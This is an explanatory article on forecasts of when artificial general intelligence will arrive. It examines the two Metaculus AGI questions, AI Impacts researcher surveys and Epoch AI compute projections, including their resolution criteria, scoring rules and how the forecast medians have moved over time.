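# Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive: Metaculus, AI Impacts and Epoch AI

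## What a forecast of artificial general intelligence says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, unlike a program that can only play chess or only read X-rays. Researchers have never agreed on the exact threshold. A forecast of when AI will reach AGI, or some other stated milestone, is called a timeline. People quoting a timeline most often cite three sources: two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, surveys of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts, and Epoch AI's work on the computing power that goes into AI models.

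Unlike the other two, Epoch AI's best-known projection is of an input, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It gives no date for AGI, and deriving one requires an assumption about how much compute AGI needs.

### The three organisations

Metaculus is an online platform that collects people's probabilities for future events and scores their accuracy. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright founded it in November 2015, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. It is now a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to public aims. By late 2025, its users had made about three million predictions on roughly 21,000 questions.

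AI Impacts is a small research group in Berkeley, California, which Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started in 2014. It is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Grace is the lead researcher, and Rick Korzekwa is the director.

Epoch AI is a research nonprofit that collects data on AI models, chips and data centres and runs its own tests of new models. It began in 2021 as a group of volunteers and became an organisation after their 2022 paper on training compute did well, according to its *Making sense of AI*. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, said in its *What is Epoch?* (2025) that donations and paid commissions fund the work, and that some clients are AI companies.

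### Reading a spread of probability

A careful forecast is a spread of probability over many years, and the single date that newspapers report is one point on it. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a hypothetical forecaster gives the following chances for some milestone.

| By the end of | Chance that it has happened |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% |
| 2028 | 25% |
| 2029 | 39% |
| 2030 | 50% |
| 2036 | 75% |
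| 2055 | 90% |

These numbers form a cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that the milestone will have arrived by each year. The curve crosses 50% at 2030, so 2030 is the median date. The interquartile range runs from the year the curve reaches 25% to the year it reaches 75%, here 2028 to 2036. The forecaster sees a 50% chance that the milestone arrives within that range, a 25% chance that it arrives earlier and a 25% chance that it arrives later.

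The example forecast has a long tail of later dates. The median comes two years after the 25% mark, the 75% mark six years after that, and the 90% mark another nineteen years later. The tail is long because the milestone cannot arrive before today, while progress could stall for decades. The last 10% also includes the chance that nobody ever reaches the milestone. An average date makes no sense if "never" is a possible outcome, but the example still has a median, which is a good reason to quote medians.

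"50% by 2030" means a 50% chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2030. The chance that it arrives during 2030 itself is 11%, the difference between 39% by the end of 2029 and 50% by the end of 2030. The most likely single year in the table (the mode) is 2028, at 15%, but the forecaster still sees a 75% chance that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of that year.

If 2030 passes without artificial general intelligence, the forecast has not failed, because it gave that outcome a 50% chance. If the forecaster has learned nothing else in the meantime, the remaining 50% must be scaled up to 100%. The old 75% mark then becomes the new median, since (75 − 50) / 50 is one half. The headline date moves from 2030 to 2036 without any change of mind about AI. One missed median proves little, since a miss was as likely as not. The usual test is calibration, which needs many settled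 forecasts. If someone is well calibrated, about half of the events they gave a 50% chance should have happened.

Real forecasts have the same shape. *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines the forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, then held for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecast peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, and its 80% interval (from the 10% mark to the 90% mark) ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also divides the forecast by American presidential term: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. Ord suggests that a sharp policymaker would hear this as "you have no idea when it will happen". That seems a little strong, as Ord partly concedes, because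 a 63% chance of arrival within two presidential terms is useful information for a government. But it is closer to the truth than summarizing the forecast as "four years", which most listeners would take to mean three to five. Ord's own forecast, for AI powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong, is wider still. In August 2026 Ord gave the interviewer Robert Wiblin a median of 2038 and could not rule out arrival within nine months.

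Newspapers have misreported AGI forecasts by mixing up different summary figures. Around the start of 2026, several reported that Kokotajlo's group had pushed back its date for AGI. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied that the Guardian, the Independent and others had compared the group's old most likely year, 2027, with a different kind of new figure, the output of a model with every parameter set to its median value. It added that some had written as if the group had once been confident of 2027. Kokotajlo's median forecast did move later, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, but by less than a comparison of 2027 with the new figures would suggest. The group has since revised its forecasts again.

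### Three ways to produce a date

Metaculus asks a crowd of forecasters to answer fixed questions. Each question has resolution criteria, the written conditions under which it counts as settled, which Metaculus compares to a legal contract. For a question about a date, each forecaster enters a probability curve and may change it whenever news arrives. The site combines these curves into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and marks the 25%, 50% and 75% points on the chart. After the event happens, administrators settle the question and the forecasters receive scores. Metaculus does not consider itself a prediction market because nobody buys or sells shares in an outcome.

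Scoring makes crowd forecasts attractive, but forecasts of AGI can be scored only after the event. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, warn that a good record on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy on an unprecedented one. They add that making a question checkable narrows it and makes its criteria easier to meet, so crowd dates are probably earlier than survey dates. That is likely right on the whole, but crowd dates can also be later, because if the criteria name a particular test and nobody runs it, the question stays open after the ability has arrived.

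AI Impacts instead surveys AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes its 2023 survey. AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. Each respondent who got a question about timing gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%, which may differ from the date the middle respondent would give.

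Such a survey reaches enough people with first-hand knowledge of the technology to show how much they disagree. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, which is a different skill from forecasting. A survey also records opinions at only one point in time. The answers from October 2023 appeared in a journal in October 2025, and a Metaculus forecaster could have updated their forecast during those two years.

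The third method calculates a forecast instead of asking directly when AGI will arrive. The modeller measures how fast some input has grown, usually training compute, which researchers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The modeller then projects that growth forward, allowing for limits on money, electricity and chips, and estimates how much compute would be enough for AGI. One well-known model, which Ajeya Cotra built in 2020 for the funder Open Philanthropy, based this last step on biology, including estimates of how much computation a human brain performs. Because each quantity is uncertain, the modeller gives it a range and combines the ranges to get a probability for each year.

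Data can support the measurement and, less firmly, the projection, but the threshold is harder to support. Sarma and colleagues point out that estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, that modest changes to them can shift the resulting date by decades, and that nobody has demonstrated the assumed step from brain-sized compute to AGI.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from August 2024, concludes that training runs of around 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will probably be possible by 2030, and that electricity is likely to be the first limit on their size. It does not forecast when AGI will arrive. A reader could accept all its conclusions and still think that AGI is fifty years away, or that a far smaller training run would be enough to produce it.

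Dates from all these methods have moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring because they regard the methods as independent, but that independence is doubtful. A Metaculus forecaster can read the surveys and look at Epoch AI's graphs, a survey respondent may have seen the Metaculus date, and a modeller chooses the uncertain parameters by judgement. The dates may move together partly because everyone is reacting to the same news and to each other.

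### Choices that move the date

Two people with identical beliefs about AI can give dates decades apart if they have different events in mind. Ord's Forethought essay compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which looks distinct from the valley but has no clear edge for hikers climbing into it. By February 2026 an article in Nature was already arguing that the best current models count as AGI. A forecaster who wants a definite answer must therefore decide what counts as AGI, and Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in use. They also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so definitions don't explain the whole dispute. But they explain enough of it that the choices below need checking before anyone compares two dates.

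Definitions of artificial general intelligence differ in which tasks a machine must do and how well it must do them. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", while AI Impacts asks about every task for its milestone of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Requiring every task sets a much higher bar, because it isn't met until machines can do the last one. The human standard also varies, from a typical worker to the best expert in each field. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same label, HLMI, for machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human, and in one passage Sarma and colleagues mistakenly attach that easier definition to the AI Impacts results.

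Forecasts differ on whether AI must be able to do physical work. Some cover only jobs that people can do remotely, which leaves out surgeons and electricians, while AI Impacts includes all human work. Metaculus requires a robotic task in its question on "general" AI but not in its question on "weakly general" AI.

A forecast can give the date when AGI becomes feasible or the date when it is in wide use. AI Impacts tells respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues separate three moments: a capability first exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it; then products and workplaces use it widely; then it has a visible effect on productivity or employment. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after factories began to electrify. AI may spread much faster, as ChatGPT did when it reached 100 million users within two months.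 Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

Both AI Impacts milestones require machines to do the work more cheaply than people. A system that drafts contracts as well as a lawyer but charges ten times as much would fail that condition, though it would pass a test of ability alone. Where prices are falling, the cost condition delays a milestone but does not prevent it.

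The Metaculus questions require a single system that passes all their tests. AI Impacts refers to "machines", so many specialised systems would count if together they covered every task.

**War and regulation.** Before asking about HLMI, AI Impacts told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so their answers are conditional on that assumption. Suppose the 50% chance by 2030 in the invented table carried the same condition, and the forecaster saw a 10% chance that a war or a ban would stop the work before the milestone arrived. The unconditional chance by 2030 would be 0.9 × 50%, or 45%, and the median would be later than 2030. The instruction also doesn't specify whether a deliberate government pause counts as a disruption, so respondents could reasonably interpret it differently.

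## The Metaculus question on weakly general AI

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), the weak AGI question, opened on Metaculus as question 3479 on 18 January 2020. The site identifies its author only as Anthony, presumably the co-founder Anthony Aguirre. Forecasters predict the date of the first system able to pass four tests, each of which a typical college-educated person could supposedly complete easily. By the second half of 2026, about 1,800 people had entered a forecast, and the median date was 3 September 2027.

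The Metaculus question asks when a system will pass four tests, but headlines tend to present the forecast as a date for something broader, as in The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. A system could pass all four tests and still be useless at most office jobs, or do those jobs very well and never pass because nobody gave it the tests.

### The four conditions

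Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the criteria in full, under the question's older title.

The first condition is that the system can "reliably" pass the kind of Turing test that chatbots had to pass for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a program and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest for chatbots, and no program ever won its silver medal. In the 2018 finals, each of the four judges spent 25 minutes per round questioning one program and one person, and met every program over four rounds, according to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. To win silver, a program had to fool half of the judges.

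Fooling two judges out of four is a noisy standard. A program that nobody could tell from a person would fool each judge half the time, so it would fool at least two of the four in only 69% of contests. It is unclear what "reliably" could mean on this test, since even a perfect imitator would fail it nearly a third of the time.

The best evidence that AI meets this condition is an experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cited by a commenter on the prediction market *AGI When?*. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. At that rate, a program would convince at least two of four judges in 94% of contests. However, the conversations lasted only five minutes, and the judges had no special expertise. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that this is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one, and a judge who finds a weak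 point can keep pressing on it. Programs can also give themselves away by knowing too much. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the bronze medal in 2018, pointed out that giving an exact figure for the population of Norway does not sound very human. A developer could probably train a program not to give such answers.

The AI of 2026 can probably pass the Turing test, but long sessions with expert judges would be much better evidence than short ones with volunteers. There is little public evidence on the newest models. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assesses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra against a long list of proposed tests of general intelligence, but for the Turing test it cites only results from earlier GPT models.

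The second condition is a score of at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that readers resolve by common sense. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" is the trophy. The criteria give Winogrande, a much larger collection of such sentences, as an example of a suitable test. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original schemas and below 80% on Winogrande, and that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on Winogrande in 2023. The leading models of 2026 would very likely score at least 90%, and a published score from any of them would settle the question.

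The third condition requires the system to reach the 75th percentile of human test-takers on the full mathematics section of an SAT (the American college entrance exam) from about 2015 to 2020. The 75th percentile was 600 out of 800 in 2016. The system gets only images of the exam pages. GPT-4 scored 700 in OpenAI's tests in 2023, and GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, so AI systems clearly have the mathematical ability this condition requires.

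The difficulty is a clause that allows the system "less than ten SAT exams as part of the training data", although other mathematics problems are allowed if they are arguably distinct from SAT exams. Developers train language models on a large share of the public web, where SAT practice papers and worked solutions are common. Taken literally, the clause probably excludes every leading model, however good it is at mathematics. Only a developer could show otherwise, by searching its own training data or by training a model on data without the exams. The clause made sense in 2020 as a guard against memorised answers. A model that can solve research problems does not need to memorise SAT answers, so a sensible judge might waive the clause, but the text does not explicitly allow this.

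The last condition concerns Montezuma's Revenge, a 1980s Atari game about exploring an underground temple. The system must learn the game from the screen and the standard controls and explore all 24 rooms, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play. The game became a famous problem in AI because it gives points so rarely that a program learning by trial and error gets almost no guidance. The condition is mainly a test of how fast a system learns. OpenAI reported in 2018 that one of its programs sometimes found all 24 rooms, but the training took on the order of two billion frames, about a hundred times the 21.6 million frames in 100 hours of play at 60 frames per second.

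Nobody appears to have published such a run by a general-purpose model. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, suggest that one might succeed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports a score of 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with a setup that kept the model's reasoning between requests. With the second setup, the model needed fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of levels. Those puzzles wait for each move, though, while Montezuma's Revenge requires well-timed jumps. A tester could pause the game between frames, which the question's phrase "the equivalent of" seems to allow. A recorded run with a count of the hours played would be good evidence, but judges would still have to decide whether a model that has read walkthroughs of the game has "learned" it within the limit.

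A "single unified software system" must meet all four conditions. Anthony explained that it should be able, for example, to talk through its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. The purpose was to exclude a set of specialised programs that merely share one interface.

The question resolves when somebody demonstrates such a system, or when its developers make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system can satisfy the criteria. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote. The resolution date is the day the system and its capabilities first became public, which could be long before the vote.

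Administrators could remove some of these doubts by clarifying the question's text. Metaculus prefers to do this soon after a question opens, because a change of meaning can hurt people who forecast on the old wording. This question has more than six years of forecasts, so a substantial rewrite would be hard to justify under that policy.

### Why the question stayed open

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. An internal model had produced the proof, and OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify it. Within days, according to AGI Society, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. After these events, it looks absurd that the Metaculus question, which involves school mathematics and an old video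 game, is still open.

One explanation is that the Loebner contest, last held in 2019 without judges, no longer exists. This matters less than it seems to, because question 3479 requires only a test "of the type" that would win silver, and administrators also try to find a functional equivalent when a source becomes defunct. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) did depend on the medal itself, and Metaculus resolved it as Ambiguous a month after it opened in September 2021. The more practical effect of the contest ending is that nobody now routinely runs a test of this kind every year.

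Metaculus also posed a simpler related question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* When it closed, 791 forecasters put the chance at 60%. The question was still unresolved in December 2024.

The missing game run is a better explanation. In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted every condition except the Atari game as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. That count is generous, because GPT-3 scored slightly below the required 90% on the Winograd schemas by OpenAI's own figures, and Mollick's SAT entry ignores the clause on training data. The three passes also belong to three different models, while the question requires one system to do everything. Newer models can presumably do what their predecessors did,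 but the criteria require a demonstration or the developer's word.

Forecasters had noticed the same obstacle earlier. One trader in a separate prediction market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, bet against this happening, citing the game and the rule about a unified system. The bet looks right in hindsight. The forecast date has also moved later for a related Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which sets a far stricter limit of less than 30 minutes of learning. In March 2025 its median was October 2025. By November 2025 that date had passed, and Metaculus showed 29 April 2026.

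The rule about a unified system was a serious obstacle in 2020, when the programs that played Atari games could not hold a conversation. It is a smaller one now that a single model can read images, discuss them and operate software. But if a language model wrote and trained a separate program to play the game, the judges would still have to decide whether the two counted as one system. The Navier–Stokes proof raised a similar problem for people claiming that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, because a different model had found the proof.

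The question is probably still open because nobody has put one model through all four tests and published the results. AI companies gain little from doing so, since they compete on newer and harder benchmarks and a Winogrande score would not impress customers. OpenAI could in principle settle the question with a paragraph addressing the four conditions, but Brockman cited no definition or test in his remark, and an honest paragraph would have to deal with the SAT exams in the training data. The delay is still more than a technicality, because the game result is missing. The game requires a model to learn to time jumps from a screen, and success on other games is only indirect evidence that it can.

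Scott Alexander, a blogger who follows forecasting closely, complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that prediction markets and Metaculus constantly catch people out "by gaming resolution criteria". That does not seem to describe this case, because a question can stay open without any gaming when its criteria name tests that researchers have stopped caring about.

### Turning 1,800 forecasts into one date

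Forecasters answer a date question by sliding and stretching a bell-shaped curve, and they can combine up to five curves with different weights. Someone might put a narrow curve on 2027, for the chance that a company soon runs the tests, and a broad one on the 2030s, in case none does. The range runs to the year 2200, and forecasters can also assign probability to later dates. In September 2025 the community gave those later dates 2.2%.

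Metaculus leaves out bots' forecasts by default and counts each person's forecast until they change or withdraw it. To combine the forecasts, the site numbers them from oldest (1) to newest and gives forecast *n* a weight proportional to e^√n, so newer forecasts count more. The headline date is the median of the combined curve.

Metaculus weights recent forecasts far more heavily than the word "community" suggests. With 1,800 forecasts, the newest 60 or so hold about half of the total weight, and the newest 190 hold about nine-tenths. A forecast entered in 2022 and never updated has practically no influence. This sensibly limits the effect of opinions formed before ChatGPT, but it also means that the headline date reflects the views of perhaps a couple of hundred recent visitors, who may differ from the other 1,600 in their interest in AI as well as in how up to date they are.

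The weights don't depend on forecasters' skill. Until November 2024, Metaculus also published the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with good records. It was only slightly more accurate on yes-or-no questions. On those that resolved in 2021, its average error (a Brier score, where lower is better) was 0.107, against 0.108 for the ordinary figure.

### What a forecaster stands to gain

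Forecasters on this question earn points, not money. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that all its scores derive from the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. For a date question, the score depends on the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true date, so a curve with a sharp peak in the wrong place scores badly. Metaculus adds a small constant to the curve's height everywhere to keep losses finite. The scoring rule is "proper", which means that forecasters can expect their best score by entering what they believe.

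Metaculus scores forecasts in two ways. The Baseline score compares a forecast with a flat curve that gives every date the same probability. On a date question it ranges from −230 to +183, and it averaged +13 over the questions that had resolved by November 2023. The Peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's on the same question, so the Peer scores on any question add up to zero.

Metaculus then averages a person's score over the whole period from the question's opening to its scheduled closing date. If the question resolves early, every remaining day counts as zero. A question on whether astronauts will land on the Moon before 2030, for example, can resolve Yes on any day but No only at the end. Without the zeros, a forecaster could raise their score by forecasting a Yes with near certainty early on, when only a Yes was possible, and switching to a low probability later.

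Question 3479, however, has a scheduled closing date of 1 January 2200. If it resolves on 3 September 2027, the median date, it will have been open for about 7.6 of its 180 years. A person who had held the best possible forecast since the first day would then receive 183 × 7.6 / 180, or about 8 points, and a person who entered the same forecast in early October 2026 would receive less than one. Both scores are lower than what an ordinary forecast earns on a typical question.

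Under these rules, forecasters have no reason to lie, but they also have little reason to study the criteria or update their forecasts. They may wait years for a score, and they will get none if Metaculus annuls the question or resolves it as Ambiguous. Forecasters can't include the probability of those outcomes in their curves, so the median is best understood as a date that assumes the question resolves properly.

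Curiosity may give forecasters some of the motivation that points do not. The question had 682 comments at the latest reading. But many participants seem to be thinking about AI in general rather than the four tests. In October 2025, the "key factors" that users had attached to the question included a war between China and Taiwan, delays in connecting data centres to the electricity grid, and a joke about an AI going to art school in Vienna. None of the five factors displayed mentioned Montezuma's Revenge, the SAT or a Turing test.

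### How the date has moved

The Decoder put the median at about 2050 in early 2020, when some 20 people had forecast. By the time of its article, 747 had forecast and the median was January 2026, having fallen by more than sixteen years in roughly one year. In May 2023 the community gave a 25% chance of resolution by July 2024, which the LessWrong post on the Loebner Prize described as hard to imagine. The median was 18 October 2025 when a trader set up the market on weak AGI by the end of 2025. Both July 2024 and 18 October 2025 passed without the question resolving.

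The later readings can be dated more closely.

| When read | 25% date | Median date | 75% date | Months from reading to median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2025 | 2025 | 2026 | 2029 | 10 to 22 |
| June 2025 | 20 Nov 2025 | 7 Feb 2027 | 4 Dec 2029 | 20 |
| September 2025 | 10 Jan 2026 | 16 Apr 2027 | 19 May 2030 | 19 |
| Late October 2025 | – | 17 Oct 2027 | – | 24 |
| February 2026 | – | Feb 2028 | – | 24 |
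| June 2026 | 11 Nov 2026 | 23 Jun 2028 | Mar 2032 | 24 |
| Between July and October 2026 | 23 Sep 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 | 1 Nov 2029 | 11 to 14 |

At the start of 2025, Metaculus displayed only the year. Between June 2025 and June 2026, the median moved more than sixteen months later. The headline forecast therefore put weakly general AI further away at the end of those twelve months than at the start, although AI improved quickly during that time.

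The median date moved later between June 2025 and June 2026, but apparently only because another year passed without a resolution. The forecasters seem to have become somewhat more optimistic about AI over that year. In June 2025, Metaculus showed a median of February 2027, with quartiles of November 2025 and December 2029. A smooth curve through those three points has about 40% of its probability before the middle of June 2026. If the forecasters had learned nothing over the year except that the question was still open, they should have removed that 40% and scaled up the rest, which would have moved the median to around the start of 2029. Metaculus instead showed June 2028.

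From October 2025 to June 2026, the median forecast stayed about 24 months ahead, as it would if the forecasters saw the same chance of the criteria being met every month. That pattern would make sense if AI already had the required abilities and the only uncertainty was when somebody would run the tests. But a constant monthly chance with a median of 24 months would put the quartiles about 10 and 48 months ahead, while those of June 2026 were about 5 and 69 months ahead. The forecasters therefore gave more weight to both very early and very late dates than a constant chance would imply. Perhaps some thought that a system on the market already qualified, while others doubted that the question would get a clean answer for many years.

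Then the median dropped by more than nine months, to 3 September 2027 in the latest Metaculus reading, with quartiles of 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. The 75% date came forward by more than two years, but the 25% date by only seven weeks. If the reading dates from October, the 25% date had already passed. Forecasters can reasonably assign probability to past dates because the question resolves to the day the winning system first became public, and the judges may recognise that system only later. Some of that probability may also come from people who have not updated their forecasts.

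No news about the four tests explains the drop. The median for Metaculus' harder question on general AI also fell by more than two years between the same two readings, which suggests that people were reacting to AI progress in general. Discussion picked up, with 65 new comments between June and the latest reading, against 52 in the roughly eight months before. It is harder to tell how many people changed their minds, because newcomers alone could have moved the date a long way. The number of forecasters rose from about 1,700 to about 1,800 between the two readings, and the newest 60 forecasts carry half of the weight.

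## The Metaculus question on general AI

Matthew Barnett, who later worked at Epoch AI, posted *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) on Metaculus on 23 August 2020, seven months after the question on weakly general AI opened. Like that question, it requires a single system to pass four tests, but the tests are harder. Newspaper reports that Metaculus forecasts AGI in the early 2030s usually refer to this question, number 5121, also called the strong AGI question. In the latest reading, from between July and October 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast, with a median date of 8 November 2030 and quartiles of 26 March 2028 and October 2036.

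### The four conditions

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money prediction market tied to the question, reproduces Barnett's criteria.

The first condition is passing a two-hour Turing test. Judges and hidden participants can exchange text, images and audio files, and the judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the humans. One pass is enough if Metaculus administrators consider the test well designed.

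The criteria do not specify how many judges a program must fool. Barnett set a pass mark in July 2022 in a separate question on a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, and quoted it in a comment on the LessWrong post *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions*. All the judges and human participants in that test must be experts on how AI systems fail. The program passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. With five humans in the test, at least half of the judges would have to pick one of them as most likely to be the machine. A perfect imitator facing four judges would pass 98% of the time, so this pass mark is much less noisy than the one for the Loebner silver medal.

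Nobody appears to have published a two-hour test with expert judges. GPT-4.5 fooled most of its judges in five-minute chats, but two hours gives a judge time to catch contradictions in a participant's life story, or to teach them a new game and see how well they play. Judges would also recognize a commercial model by the refusals its developer trained into it, so a company would probably have to prepare a special version for the test.

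The second condition requires the system to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, a 1979 Formula One car, or something equivalent, using suitable motors and mechanical hands and instructions written for people. The criteria link to assembly guides from DeAgostini, a publisher that sells such kits in instalments. They set no time limit or success rate, so a robot that succeeded once after many failures would qualify. That is generous, but the robot must still fit many small parts in the right order and detect its own mistakes, and nobody appears to have demonstrated a complete build.

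The third condition is a high score on MMLU, a dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to astronomy. Barnett originally required an average of 90% and at least 75% in every subject. The copy of the criteria in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, stored on 26 February 2026, requires only the 90% average. The 75% minimum was a problem because MMLU's virology section is known for wrong answer keys, which lower the score of any system that knows the subject. Today's leading models meet the 90% requirement. OpenAI reported an average of 92% for its o1 model in September 2024.

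The last condition is that the system reach 90% "top-1 strict accuracy" on the job-interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark by Hendrycks, Steven Basart and colleagues. Under this measure, a problem counts as solved only if the system's single answer passes every test. *Forecasting AGI*, an early-2025 post from the blog Forecasting AI Futures, found a score of 22% for GPT-4 and guessed that OpenAI's o3 would exceed 50%. It also noted that developers had not run most of the best models on APPS.

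Results on harder benchmarks suggest that the models of 2026 can solve these problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI reached 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competition problems, by the end of 2025. Todd had forecast 23% by the end of 2026. It is less clear that a score of 90% on APPS is possible, because even a perfect programmer would fall short if more than a tenth of its interview problems have faulty tests.

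As with the weak AGI question, one unified system must be able to pass all four tests. Here, though, a committee of Barnett and two AI experts can resolve the question on its own authority, instead of only settling disputes. This is useful because the committee could rule that a system qualifies even if nobody had run all four tests.

### Robotic assembly or the Turing test

The MMLU requirement has been met and the APPS requirement is probably within reach, so the date should depend on whether the model car or the two-hour conversation takes longer. In early 2025, *Forecasting AGI* named robotics as the likely limit. Forecasts on Barnett's separate Turing test question can help check this, because they show when forecasters expect a machine to pass a long test that doesn't require it to build anything.

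In February 2025, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median of 7 February 2029, only 14 months before the median for general AI. By October 2025, the Turing test date had slipped three months, to 10 May 2029, and the general AI date three and a half years, to October 2033. This suggests that forecasters had not simply become more pessimistic about AI progress, since that should have delayed both dates substantially.

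In the October forecasts, the chance that a machine would have passed the Turing test reached 75% in October 2033, the same month in which the chance of general AI reached 50%. If everyone held both views, there would be a 25% chance that by then a machine had passed the Turing test but some other condition was unmet. The chance that only the Turing test was unmet would be smaller. Assuming that progress on one condition does not make progress on the others less likely, the chance that the other three are all met by October 2033 is at most 67% (0.50 / 0.75). Subtracting the 50% chance that all four are met leaves a rough upper limit of 17% for the chance that only the Turing test is unmet.

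The forecasts in October 2025 therefore implied that the robot requirement was more likely than the conversation requirement to delay the question's resolution. The separate Turing test question requires expert judges, so its test is probably harder than the one in question 5121, which strengthens this conclusion. However, only 175 people had forecast on the separate question, compared with about 1,800 on general AI, and the difference in forecasts may reflect disagreement between the two groups.

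The calculation also assumes that people forecast on the written conditions, but some evidence suggests they don't. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy from 15 March 2026, lists eight "key factors" that users had attached to the question. A war over Taiwan had 84 votes and strong American regulation of AI companies had 52, but none of the eight mentioned robots.

Still, robotic assembly is the best candidate for the last requirement to be met. The Turing test needs money, expert judges and a company willing to let its model pretend to be human, but it may not need much more ability than the best models already have. Assembling the model car probably does. If a robot did build one, the committee would have good reason to look for evidence on the Turing test or to arrange a trial. The lack of a test is therefore less likely to block this question than the lack of an Atari attempt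 is to block the question on weakly general AI.

### How the date has moved

The median forecast was about 2040 at the end of October 2022 and 2030 by early 2025. It then moved later for most of 2025 before returning to 2030.

| When read | 25% date | Median date | 75% date | Weak AGI median | Gap between medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 Feb 2025 | 10 Oct 2026 | 4 Apr 2030 | 18 Apr 2038 | 2026 | 3 to 4 years |
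| 13 Oct 2025 | – | Oct 2033 | – | 15 Aug 2027 | 6 years 2 months |
| 30 Oct 2025 | 13 Oct 2028 | Jun 2033 | Jun 2045 | 17 Oct 2027 | 5 years 8 months |
| 26 Feb 2026 | – | Apr 2033 | – | Feb 2028 | 5 years 2 months |
| 15 Mar 2026 | – | Sep 2032 | – | – | – |
| 20 Mar 2026 | – | Aug 2032 | – | 11 Apr 2028 | 4 years 4 months |
| 20 Jun 2026 | 20 Mar 2029 | Feb 2033 | Jun 2041 | 23 Jun 2028 | 4 years 8 months |
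| Between July and October 2026 | 26 Mar 2028 | 8 Nov 2030 | Oct 2036 | 3 Sep 2027 | 3 years 2 months |

Metaculus changed the question during this period. In mid-October 2025 it was due to close on 24 December 2199. By 26 February 2026 the chart ran only to 2079, and the closing date is now in 2080. The change probably had little effect on the median, because forecasters can still assign probability to dates beyond the end of the chart. In February 2025 they had put only 1.7% beyond the end of 2199. The medians before and after the change are also close, at June 2033 and April 2033.

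The 75% date deserves more caution. It moved four years earlier between the end of October 2025 and June 2026, although the median moved by only four months. Forecasters may have compressed their late dates a little when they drew new curves on a shorter scale, or they may have become more confident that progress would not stall for decades. The available readings are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

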